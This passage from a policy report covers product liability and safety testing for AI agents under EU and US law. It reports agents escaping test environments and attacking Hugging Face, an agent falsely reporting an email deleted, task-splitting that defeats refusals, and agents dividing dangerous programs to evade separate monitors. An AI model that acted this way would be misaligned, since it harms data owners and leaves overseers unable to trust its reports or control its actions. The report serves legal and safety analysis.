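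Under this plan, three steps in the hiring example would go differently. In step (b), the program would block the unfamiliar CV-scoring service, and the agent would rank the applicants without it. In step (c), the three subagents could run only if the other vendor's model was one of the two in the plan. In step (d), the agent could not save a preference that the manager had never stated.

The vendor could still add the scoring service later if its plan included adding tools of that kind. It would sign an agreement with the supplier, run the test applications with and without the service, and compare the results to those of both the original agent and the latest version. If the results fell outside the limits, it would record the failure and leave the service out.

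## Product liability

Most of the AI Act's duties, including any plan for future changes, apply before anyone suffers harm. A court hearing a product liability claim must decide, after the harm, which product caused it, what state the product was in, which date counts for judging its safety, and who controlled it then. With an agent, all of this can be in dispute, because the software that caused the harm may differ from the software the customer bought.

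*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, now governs product liability claims in the EU. It makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

### Software, dates and national laws

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. According to its recitals, this applies however the software is supplied, so an agent that runs only on its vendor's servers is also a product. A provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own name.

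Information is not a product, so a mistake in an e-book does not lead to product liability. A manufacturer might use this exclusion to defend a chatbot that gave bad advice. The exclusion is much less useful when an agent deletes a file, because the deletion is an action by the software rather than information given to the user.

Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

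The new rules apply to products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. A correction in May 2026 changed the date in the original text from 9 December to 8 December.

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs and that twelve other states had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria held a consultation until 12 November, but its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. If a country is late, consumers there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. The country's courts must apply the old national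 law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

### Control after the sale

Product liability law traditionally judges a product as it was when the manufacturer supplied it. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose later. This defence makes more sense for a ladder that rusts in someone's garden than for software that the company can change every week after selling it.

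The Directive therefore limits the defence through the concept of *manufacturer's control*. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control in either of these situations:

- It connects or supplies a component or modifies the product, or it authorises or consents to someone else doing so.
- It is able to supply updates or upgrades, itself or through another company.

An agent's vendor will nearly always meet the second condition, because it can update the program on its own servers at any time. Under Article 11(2), the vendor cannot argue that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was within its control, whether that was software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. Article 7(2)(e) also moves the date for judging safety to when the product left the manufacturer's control, which for an online agent may not happen until the vendor shuts it down.

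However, a vendor that can update its agent does not obviously control everything the agent uses. The recitals treat outside components separately and require the manufacturer's consent to their connection or supply, so a vendor can control its agent without controlling a tool that the agent calls.

Article 7(2) also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features, and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. According to the recitals, a company that builds a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains responsible for the harm this causes. Unexpected behaviour is not always a defect, since the claimant must still show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. But the manufacturer cannot excuse itself by saying that it did not expect the behaviour.

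### When learning makes a product new

The Directive uses product safety law's threshold for substantial modification where one exists. Otherwise, Article 4(18) applies its own test, which closely resembles the Blue Guide's test for software. Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if it makes an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type and also creates or alters a hazard or increases the risk.

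The AI Act's definition is presumably decisive for a high-risk agent. Most consumer agents never go through a conformity assessment, so a court applying that definition would have nothing to compare them with. General product safety law or the Directive's own test seems more suitable for them.

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. A retailer that adds payment tools to a general agent and resells it could become a manufacturer in this way. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part of the agent that its modification did not affect. A consumer who adds a tool at home does not become a manufacturer, because both supplying a product and putting it into service require a commercial activity.

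An agent can also change while a customer is using it, without anyone supplying it again. Under Recital 40, if an update or "the continuous learning of an AI system" leads to a substantial modification, the modified product counts as made available or put into service when the modification actually happens, even if nobody sells or delivers anything. Of all the EU provisions on new products, this comes closest to treating an agent as newly supplied just because it has been running.

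The main practical effect of a substantial modification is to restart the time limit for compensation claims. Under Article 17, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, unless the injured person has started proceedings. If a vendor supplies an agent in January 2027, the ten-year period ends in January 2037. If the agent's learning substantially modifies it in June 2031, a new period runs until June 2041. Smaller updates do not extend the period. A separate three-year limit runs from when the injured person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

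Recital 40 may also bring older agents under the new rules. An agent sold in November 2026 starts under the 1985 regime. If it is substantially modified in 2028, it arguably counts as a product put into service that year, and the new Directive would apply. This isn't explicit in any article, but it follows from treating the modified agent as a new product.

The recital fits the purpose of the rule better than requiring a separate event after the modification would, and the wording of Article 17 leaves room for it. The article starts the new period when someone makes the product available "following its substantial modification". A manufacturer could object that this sounds like a separate, later event, and that a recital cannot change an article. But if a court agreed, the new period might never start for an agent that stays on the same servers with the same customers.

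The date of a gradual modification is harder to determine. Suppose an agent saves notes about its user's habits from 2027 to 2031 and slowly moves from archiving old files to deleting them. Recital 40 assumes that this modification has a date. The most sensible choice is probably the day the agent's behaviour first went beyond what the risk assessment covered, but finding it requires records of both the notes and the behaviour. Claimants will tend to argue for a late date, and manufacturers for an early one or none at all.

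The Directive does not define continuous learning, so a manufacturer could also argue that saved notes do not count as learning. That argument seems as weak as the similar one under the AI Act.

Most liability claims will not depend on whether an agent has become a new product. If an agent causes harm in its second year and its vendor can still update it, the vendor is liable for later defects in its software either way. Regulators have to identify when a modification occurred to know when to require a new assessment, but a court can often decide a liability claim without doing so.

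### A destroyed photo archive

Suppose that in 2028 a consumer subscribes to a personal assistant agent from an EU company and asks it to free up space in an online storage account. The agent connects a third-party tool that finds duplicate pictures, then starts a subagent to go through the folders. The tool marks many similar photos as duplicates, such as pictures of the same children in the same garden in different years. The subagent deletes 38,000 of the consumer's 40,000 photos and empties the recycle bin.

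The Directive covers this kind of *damage*, because Article 6 includes the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes. If a specialist recovers 15,000 of the photos for €600, the consumer can claim the €600. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears, which generally makes small claims more worthwhile. The other 23,000 photos may have had no market value, and compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. If the consumer had a free backup of everything, they would have no material loss to claim.

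If the consumer sometimes sold photos from the archive, the Directive would not cover the archive, because it excludes data used even partly for work. It does cover a camera used partly for work. According to the recitals, lawmakers treated data differently to avoid too many lawsuits.

The consumer must next show a *defect*. The consumer can argue that the defect is in the design, which let the agent permanently delete thousands of photos without asking or keeping a copy. People can reasonably expect better from a product sold for tidying up their files. The consumer can give the same answer if the vendor argues that every language model makes mistakes and that one mistake does not make a product defective. A warning that "the assistant can make mistakes" would not be enough, because under the recitals manufacturers cannot avoid liability by listing everything that could go wrong.

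A court can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes during ordinary use. An assistant that deletes almost an entire archive when asked to free up some space seems fairly similar, although the vendor could reply that the consumer asked for files to be deleted.

To prove *causation*, the consumer needs to know what happened between the request and the deletion, and the vendor holds most of that information. Once the consumer makes the claim plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as the logs of tool calls and the instructions the agent wrote for the subagent. The court can require the vendor to present it in an understandable form. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

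The vendor may have kept no logs of its subagents. It would then have nothing to disclose, so the presumption for refusing to disclose evidence may not apply. If a safety law required the logs, their absence would support a presumption of defect, but the AI Act requires them only for high-risk systems, and a personal assistant is normally not one. The consumer would probably have to rely on Article 10(4) of the Product Liability Directive. Under this provision, a court presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving it, for example because the technology is complex. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

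Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language for this provision, so the same claim could be slightly easier to prove in those countries. Courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows such differences.

### A tool the manufacturer approved

If the duplicate finder is in the vendor's catalogue and the vendor presents it as part of the assistant, the tool is a component within the vendor's control. Article 8(1) then makes the vendor liable for the tool's defects as well as the assistant's. The recitals give the example of a smart television sold as including a video app that the owner has to download from another company's website. The television's manufacturer and the app's maker are both liable for a defect in the app.

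The consumer can therefore sue the vendor without first finding out whether the agent or the tool was at fault. For example, the tool may have rated two photos as 80% similar, and the agent may have decided that 80% was enough to delete one. The tool's maker can then defend itself by showing that the defect comes from the agent's design, but the vendor remains liable either way.

If both companies are liable, the consumer can claim the full amount from either one. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. A vendor cannot recover a share from the tool's maker if the maker was a small company when it supplied the tool and the vendor had waived that right by contract.

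The subagent adds little difficulty here because the vendor's program started it, so a court would most naturally treat it as part of the assistant. If the subagent ran on another company's model that the vendor had chosen, that model would be another approved component.

### A tool the agent found

The vendor is in a better position if its agent found the duplicate finder in an online directory. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. The vendor can argue that it only made connections possible.

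The consumer can reply that this passage is about consent to what other people do, such as when an owner connects a speaker to a smart home system. Article 4(5) also covers connections that the manufacturer makes itself. Here, the vendor's own software chose the tool and connected it, and the consumer did not know that the tool existed. On this view, the vendor made the connection, so whether it consented does not matter.

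The vendor's best response is that the agent acted for the consumer, through the consumer's account and with their permission. Similarly, a person who uses a browser to install a bad extension has installed it, even though the browser did the technical work. But that person chose the extension, whereas this consumer only asked for more space. The consumer's argument therefore seems stronger, unless the consumer had turned on a setting that let the agent use unknown tools.

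The consumer can also argue that the agent itself is defective because it acts on an unfamiliar service's results without checking them. This argument is probably safer because it concerns only the vendor's own software, and a vendor that sells an agent able to look for tools can foresee that some tools will be bad.

An injured person can also sue the tool's maker if the maker supplied the tool commercially. If a hobbyist published it as free and open-source software, the Directive does not apply to the hobbyist, and the vendor may be the only company left to sue.

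### The vendor's defences

The choice between these arguments also affects whether the vendor can use the defence that the defect arose after the sale. The vendor cannot use it for the approved tool, because that software is within its control. For the tool the agent found, the defence could succeed if the only defect was in the tool and a court decided that the tool was outside the vendor's control. The defence fails if the defect was the agent's readiness to trust any tool, because that defect was already present when the vendor supplied the agent.

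A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the product was under its control. This depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible, not on what the manufacturer itself knew. The vendor of the assistant would have to show that the risk was still undiscoverable in 2028, which is implausible because software deleting the wrong files is a familiar problem. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude this defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for most products.

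The vendor cannot rely on its terms of service, because Article 15 prevents a contract from limiting liability towards the injured person. It could ask for a reduction if the consumer was at fault, for example by approving a clear warning that 38,000 photos would be lost. But it could not blame the consumer for the agent's decisions, because Article 13 refers to the fault of any *person* for whom the injured person is responsible, and an agent is not a person.

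### Lost jobs and lost money

The Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Its recitals state that discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss do not lead to liability by themselves. Pure economic loss is lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data.

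The hiring example therefore falls mostly outside product liability. If the agent wrongly ranks an applicant last, the applicant may lose a salary and suffer discrimination, but neither is enough for a claim. The employer cannot claim for a bad hire either, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. An applicant who became ill after the rejection could in theory claim for treatment and lost income, but would have to show that the agent was unsafe and that the ranking caused the illness. Applicants are more likely to succeed under discrimination or data protection law, which the Directive leaves in place.

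The new rules impose liability without fault only for the kinds of damage on the Directive's list. General descriptions can easily suggest wider protection, as when Januschewsky tells small software businesses that anyone who commercially offers an app or AI tool is liable without fault for damage from it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the limit clear and contrasts the new rules with the bank JPMorgan Chase's 13 October warning that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses.

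If a shopping agent pays €2,000 to a fraudulent seller, the customer has lost money but no property or data, so the Directive gives no claim against the agent's vendor. If the agent instead deletes the only copy of the key to a private cryptocurrency wallet worth €2,000, the Directive seems to cover the loss, because the key is data and the loss results from its destruction. Oddly, the Directive would not cover the loss if the agent had sent the same cryptocurrency to a stranger, because that loss would be purely economic.

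### Agents that never reached the market

Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose agent left its test environment would try to rely on this defence.

The defence is less certain under the Directive, which defines putting into service more broadly than the AI Act does. Putting into service means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed the product on the market before. The use does not have to match an intended purpose, and manufacturers include anyone who develops a product for their own use. If a company's staff in the EU use an unreleased agent to write its commercial software, the company has probably put that agent into service.

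A test is harder to classify. A claimant can argue that an AI company tests models as part of its business and that running an agent is using it. The company can reply that it was still making the product, which seems to be the better argument, especially if the test ran outside the EU, although the claimant could say that the agent was in use wherever it acted.

Similar disagreements exist under the AI Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent goes into service by escaping during development. A Commission official took the opposite view where an escape affects the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Neither was discussing the Directive, but a court could face the same arguments under it.

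Recital 49 describes a manufacturer that can prove someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will, for example by stealing a prototype. An agent that gets out by itself does not fit this description, because no other person caused it to leave. But the article is broader and requires only that the manufacturer did not supply the product or put it into service.

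Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher Soares interviewed about the AI Act, asks whether it should be enough for a developer to say it did not want the escape, or whether someone should examine what the developer did to prevent it. The second approach would reward careful developers, but it fits poorly with liability without fault, where precautions normally do not affect whether the developer is liable. A court applying the Directive should probably decide only whether the developer had put the agent into service. Precautions belong in a negligence claim under national law, which the Directive still allows.

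The Directive would have done little for the victims of the 2026 incidents. The incidents happened before it applied, most of the known victims were organisations, and its recitals distinguish data loss from data leaks. The Directive would matter more if a future test agent deleted private photos from a storage service.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute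 says several members are concerned that people and businesses in Europe are not fully protected when AI companies run harmful experiments. The text of the Product Liability Directive supports that concern, especially for businesses, which could not claim under it even if the agent had been on sale.

### Liability in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, and courts have traditionally judged a product by its condition when the seller supplied it. They have also had to decide whether software is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in its conversations. This resembles the EU's distinction between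 software and information, and it should help claimants who complain about what an agent did.

The ruling decided only that the claims could proceed. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled. Courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, as a defense.

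Congress could create a common rule. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims in federal court. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties later sought civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, partly to give companies a stronger reason to prevent attacks by their agents.

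Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. In the photo example, a California vendor could not avoid liability just because the agent chose the tool by itself. The consumer would still need a legal ground for the claim.

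The first suit over the Hugging Face incident relies on that law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the suit alleges unfair business practices and unauthorised access to computers, and seeks a court order to prevent further intrusions. These are not product liability claims, so LASST does not have to show that the prototype was ever on sale. But it alleges that OpenAI *knowingly* caused the access, through employees or officers who knew about it or deliberately ignored it. Even if OpenAI cannot blame the agent, LASST still has to prove what those people knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

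California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable and one of at least 80 cyber incidents. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

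Other recent suits against OpenAI have less to do with agents. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private claimants in one week of October, and find that many of the states' allegations echo earlier ones against Meta. The two California suits are more relevant because they concern how OpenAI developed and tested its models. If they succeed, a developer could be liable for what its agent does during a test, without a court having to decide when the agent became a product.

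## Whether safety evidence carries over to combinations

Courts and regulators need evidence of how safe an agent was, and much of that evidence comes from tests of its parts. The developer tests the model, the supplier of a scoring service tests the scores, and the vendor tests the agent with the tools it expects customers to use. An agent that combines these parts during a task may create a combination that nobody has tested. How useful the earlier tests are for judging that combination depends on whether the parts can do things together that none can do alone.

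### Thirty tools, 27,000 sequences

Thirty tools can be combined in too many ways to test, with 435 possible pairs and 4,060 sets of three. If an agent makes three calls in a row and can use the same tool more than once, there are 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000, possible sequences. The order matters because an agent that copies a folder before emptying it still has the files, but one that empties the folder first loses them.

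If each of the thirty tools accepted just ten kinds of input, there would be 300 possible calls and 27 million sequences of three calls. Adding a thirty-first tool creates another 2,791 sequences of three tools, not counting differences in input.

A vendor doesn't have to test them all. A calendar and a currency converter can do little harm together, so it makes sense to concentrate on tools that send messages, move money or delete things. The vendor could also test a random sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen sequences produced no failures, the vendor could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand sequences fail. That still allows for up to 27 dangerous sequences among the 27,000, and because an agent doesn't choose its sequences at random, it might use one of those 27 every day.

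### Two safe parts and an unsafe pair

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that safe parts can combine into an unsafe whole, using an example with only two parts. In a hiring agent, one part could be a tool that reads applicants' confidential files but cannot send anything. The other could be a tool that emails people outside the company but cannot open files. Neither tool alone can disclose a confidential file, but an agent with both can.

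Spera describes such a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules about which capabilities together produce others. The *closure* of a set, written cl, is everything the system can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. If *r* is reading files, *s* is sending emails and *f* is the forbidden disclosure, the only rule is that *r* and *s* together produce *f*:

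- cl({r}) = {r}
- cl({s}) = {s}
- cl({r, s}) = {r, s, f}

The first two sets are safe but the third is not, because the rule needs two inputs. If every rule needed only one, the pair could reach only what at least one member could reach alone, so testing each member separately would be enough.

Testing every pair could still miss some dangerous combinations. If disclosure also required a tool to decrypt the files, all 435 pairs would pass and testing would miss the dangerous set of three.

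Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of failure for decades. Spera's more novel contribution is to estimate how often agents' tasks have the structure that makes such failures possible. Of 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, such as offering a package price, which requires both a flight and a hotel. The estimate also relies partly on an automated method for detecting these steps, and Spera has not yet reported results for two further datasets.

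*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) extends the problem to agents that exchange messages. For example, a system might have two senders and two receivers, numbered 1 and 2. Each sender sends only its own number, and each receiver runs a dangerous program only if it receives its own number. All four are harmless alone. Sender 1 is also harmless with receiver 2, and sender 2 with receiver 1, so a list of approved agents that allows every safe pair must include all four. But that list also allows sender 1 to work with receiver 1, which is dangerous.

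No list of individually approved agents can therefore allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. A regulator could use a stricter list, for example one that leaves out both receivers, but this would also prohibit some harmless pairs. Prohibiting them may be acceptable for hiring or medical care, but it would be hard to justify for ordinary office work.

Monitoring each agent separately has a similar weakness. Franco and Gershenson prove that two agents can divide a dangerous program so that neither runs anything dangerous by itself. If each vendor monitors only its own agent, neither monitor will detect the danger. A monitor with access to both agents is more likely to detect the whole program, but vendors may be reluctant to give each other that access.

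### Experiments with combined models

In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested combinations of real models for their paper *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Nugteren reports that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when the models worked separately. The paper is about deliberate misuse, so the figures do not measure how often combined models cause harm by accident. Both models are also long out of date.

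Franco and Gershenson cite a similar experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues, in which models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of complete harmful tasks. When the researchers divided the tasks into harmless-looking parts and submitted each part in a separate session, the refusal rate fell to between 5.5% and 16.6%. An orchestrator that divides a task among subagents could cause the same loss of context without anyone intending it, though these figures come from deliberate attempts.

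A test result can also depend heavily on the setting. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that one type of attack succeeded in 50% of tests in a workflow for the messaging service Slack, but in none of the tests in a banking workflow. A vendor that had tested only the banking workflow would have badly underestimated the risk in the Slack workflow.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between testing a model for harmful text and testing an agent for harmful actions. An agent that gives a polite, harmless answer while sending private data elsewhere through a tool call would pass the text test but fail the action test.

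### Agents with email and a command line

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a more realistic setting. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make six agents fail. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory, shared chat channels and unrestricted command-line access. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent owned by someone else to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email program and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. Separate tests of the model and the email program might well have missed this error, because it came from treating a local reset as a deletion from the server.

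An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence that a task succeeded. A vendor relying on such reports would have counted this task as a success, and would have had to check the mailbox to find the error.

Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email when a researcher asked for it directly. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent forwarded it, including the number and bank details. The agent would have passed a test that included only the direct request.

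Contact between agents sometimes made matters worse. After an outsider planted a set of rules that he or she could edit later, one agent shared a link to them with another agent without being asked. In another case, two agents correctly rejected an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's chat account, but both confirmed the owner's identity by asking through that same account, so their agreement added little assurance. Two checks that each miss 10% of frauds will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they make the same mistakes.

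In one case, one agent had refused a suspicious request to move a file, while another had complied. When they exchanged summaries of their work, the first flagged the danger and both adopted the more cautious policy. Combining agents can therefore correct a weakness in one of them as well as spread it.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and did not try to measure how common they are. The agents ran on early software with few restrictions, so a commercial product with narrower permissions might avoid some of the failures.

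When a combination fails, it is hard to tell which part was responsible. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI systems identified the responsible agent in only 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were still unsure about 15% to 30% of them. A vendor may therefore know that a combination is unsafe without knowing which part to repair or retest.

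### A simulated measure of drift

Drift can make even tests of a whole system out of date. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes the Agent Stability Index to measure it in groups of agents. It combines twelve measures in four groups: consistency of answers (C), tool use (T), coordination between agents (I) and behavioural boundaries (B), which include new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. Each group has a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability:

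ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

The first 20 interactions provide the baseline. The index then covers 50 interactions at a time, and a score below 0.75 in three consecutive periods counts as drift.

Rath simulated 847 workflows, in which drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and conflicts between agents rose from 0.08 to 0.47 per task. These figures are projections, although the paper's limitations section refers to financial services data and observation periods of up to 18 months, as if Rath had observed working agents. The results largely reflect the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

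The index is more useful as a list of things to measure, but the combined score can still hide a serious problem. If coordination broke down completely (I = 0) while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not *below* the threshold and so would not indicate drift. A vendor should also set a separate limit for each group.

### When tests of the parts are enough

In Spera's model, safety does carry over under some conditions. A *minimal unsafe set* is a dangerous combination of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. Agents that are safe alone are unsafe together only if their combined capabilities include every member of such a set. In the example, the only minimal unsafe set is reading files and sending emails. The vendor could safely give the agent that reads files a calendar and a currency converter, as long as neither can send information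 out.

In this model, every subset of a safe set is also safe. If all thirty tools are safe together, so are their 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, so one calculation can replace thousands of checks. The vendor can quickly repeat the calculation when it adds a tool or discovers a new rule.

This calculation is about what the tools make possible. Running the agent once with all thirty tools switched on would not be enough, because it might use only four.

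The calculation is reliable only if the list of rules is complete. If the vendor forgets that the calendar can email invitations, the calculation will wrongly show that the agent cannot send anything. The list also leaves out any service that the agent finds during a task. In the model, removing a capability never creates a danger, but this is false if the capability is a safeguard. For example, removing a tool that requires a recruiter to approve each email could make the agent less safe.

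The permissions also have to hold in practice, so Nannini and colleagues want providers to enforce them outside the language model. Separate agents must have no hidden connection, such as a shared folder or memory, that could let one pass files to the other.

If two subagents need to communicate, the vendor can restrict what they exchange. Suppose one reads CVs and chooses whom to interview, while the other sends the invitations. If they exchange free text, the first could pass on an applicant's medical history, and the second could include it in an email. The vendor could instead deny the second subagent access to the applicants' files and let the first send it only an applicant number and one of 40 interview times. With 200 applicants, there are 8,000 possible messages, few enough for the vendor to test them all.

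Franco and Gershenson give some theoretical support for limits of this kind. A computer can in principle determine whether a whole system is safe if it can recognise every dangerous request and if there are fixed limits on the size of each agent's context, the values in it and the running time of its tools. But the number of cases to check can grow very quickly. In their formula, an agent whose context holds L entries, each a number up to B, has at most (B + 3)^L possible contexts. With four entries and numbers up to 7, the maximum is 10,000 contexts for one agent and a trillion combinations for three. Real contexts are far larger, so an exhaustive check is realistic only for small, tightly restricted systems.

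Isolation also protects only what is outside the isolated area. Shapira and colleagues ran each agent on its own virtual machine, which kept the agents away from the researchers' personal computers but did not protect the owners' emails, which the agents needed to access. Isolation can fail too, as it did in the tests that led to OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

These methods work best against harms that require a forbidden action, such as disclosing a file. They would not prevent the unfair merged ranking in the hiring example, because merging the lists is permitted.

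### What companies disclose about their tests

Public evidence about deployed agents is limited. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such products, covered 67 systems available in 2024. Only six (9%) had public information on external safety evaluations, and only five on internal ones.

The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covered 30 prominent products as of 31 December 2025. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. It documented third-party testing for only three (10%): Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. The two editions chose systems by different criteria, so their figures do not show a trend.

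Many of the published tests concern the underlying model. Only four products had a safety document specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy disclose any safety evaluation of the agent.

Documentation is also scarce for the safeguards that could make tests of parts more informative. Staufer and colleagues found isolation documented for nine of the 30 products and limits on tool permissions for eight. They used public information and developers' comments, so some companies may have had undisclosed safeguards or test results. Products may also have changed since the end of 2025.

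Of the 30 products, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The protocol makes it easier for customers to add tools that the agent's developer has never tested.

No developer can test its agent with every possible partner, and each sees only its own side of an interaction. Nugteren suggests testing types of situation instead, such as conflicting instructions or work with a system that pursues a different goal, and building test environments that several providers share. Nugteren also wants model developers to state where they have not done multi-agent testing. The vendor of the office agent would then know which combinations it had to test itself.

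## Boundary definitions compared

Safety tests are evidence only about the combinations that somebody tested. A legal boundary for new deployments should therefore show when that evidence has stopped applying, without requiring more assessments than companies can afford. At least six events could mark the boundary:

- *New model:* a developer supplies a newly trained model.
- *Released version:* a company releases a new version of a system, such as version 5 of the office agent.
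- *Running instance:* a copy of an agent or subagent starts.
- *Exit from the assessed envelope:* the agent goes beyond the range of tools, behaviour and uses that the original assessment examined.
- *Consequential action:* the agent does something on a list of serious acts, such as paying money, deleting records or rejecting an applicant.
- *Grant of authority:* a person or an agent permits another agent or a tool to do something, usually by giving it a credential such as an access key.

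The EU's rules on general-purpose models already use something like the first trigger, and substantial modification resembles an exit from the envelope.

### What a good boundary has to do

Someone must be able to tell that an agent has reached the boundary in time to prevent harm. Records must also show when the agent crossed it, because a regulator may investigate months later. The boundary should be hard to evade by splitting a large change into small ones or a large system into pieces. A company that runs thousands of tasks a day must be able to afford the checks. A person or organisation must also be accountable for each crossing, since an agent cannot be.

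Finally, earlier safety evidence should stay valid until the agent crosses the boundary. A law requiring a new assessment of every agent each 1 January would fail this test, because an agent that connected to a new scoring service in February would work for almost eleven months on evidence that no longer described it. The law would still have advantages. Everyone would know the date in advance, nobody could avoid assessment by splitting a change into smaller ones, one assessment a year would be affordable, and the vendor would clearly be responsible.

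### Six triggers, six cases

The table applies the triggers to a purpose-built hiring agent. Its vendor assessed it with a short catalogue of tools and up to three subagents that are copies of the agent. "Yes" means the event is a new deployment.

| Trigger | Catalogue tool | Discovered tool | Copied subagent | Subagent on another vendor's model | Memory drift | Agent publishes an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
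| New model | No | No | No | No, if the model is already on the market | No | No, if it uses an existing model |
| Released version | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Running instance | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only when a new session starts | Yes, each time someone runs it |
| Exit from the envelope | No | Yes | No, up to three | Yes, unless the vendor tested that model | Yes, once results leave the tested range | Yes |
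| Consequential action | Only if the tool performs a listed act | Only if the tool performs a listed act | No | No | No, though later rejections count | Yes, if publishing is on the list |
| Grant of authority | Only when the agent first gets access | Yes | Yes, if it gets its own credential | Yes, if it gets its own credential | No | Yes, if the new agent gets a credential |

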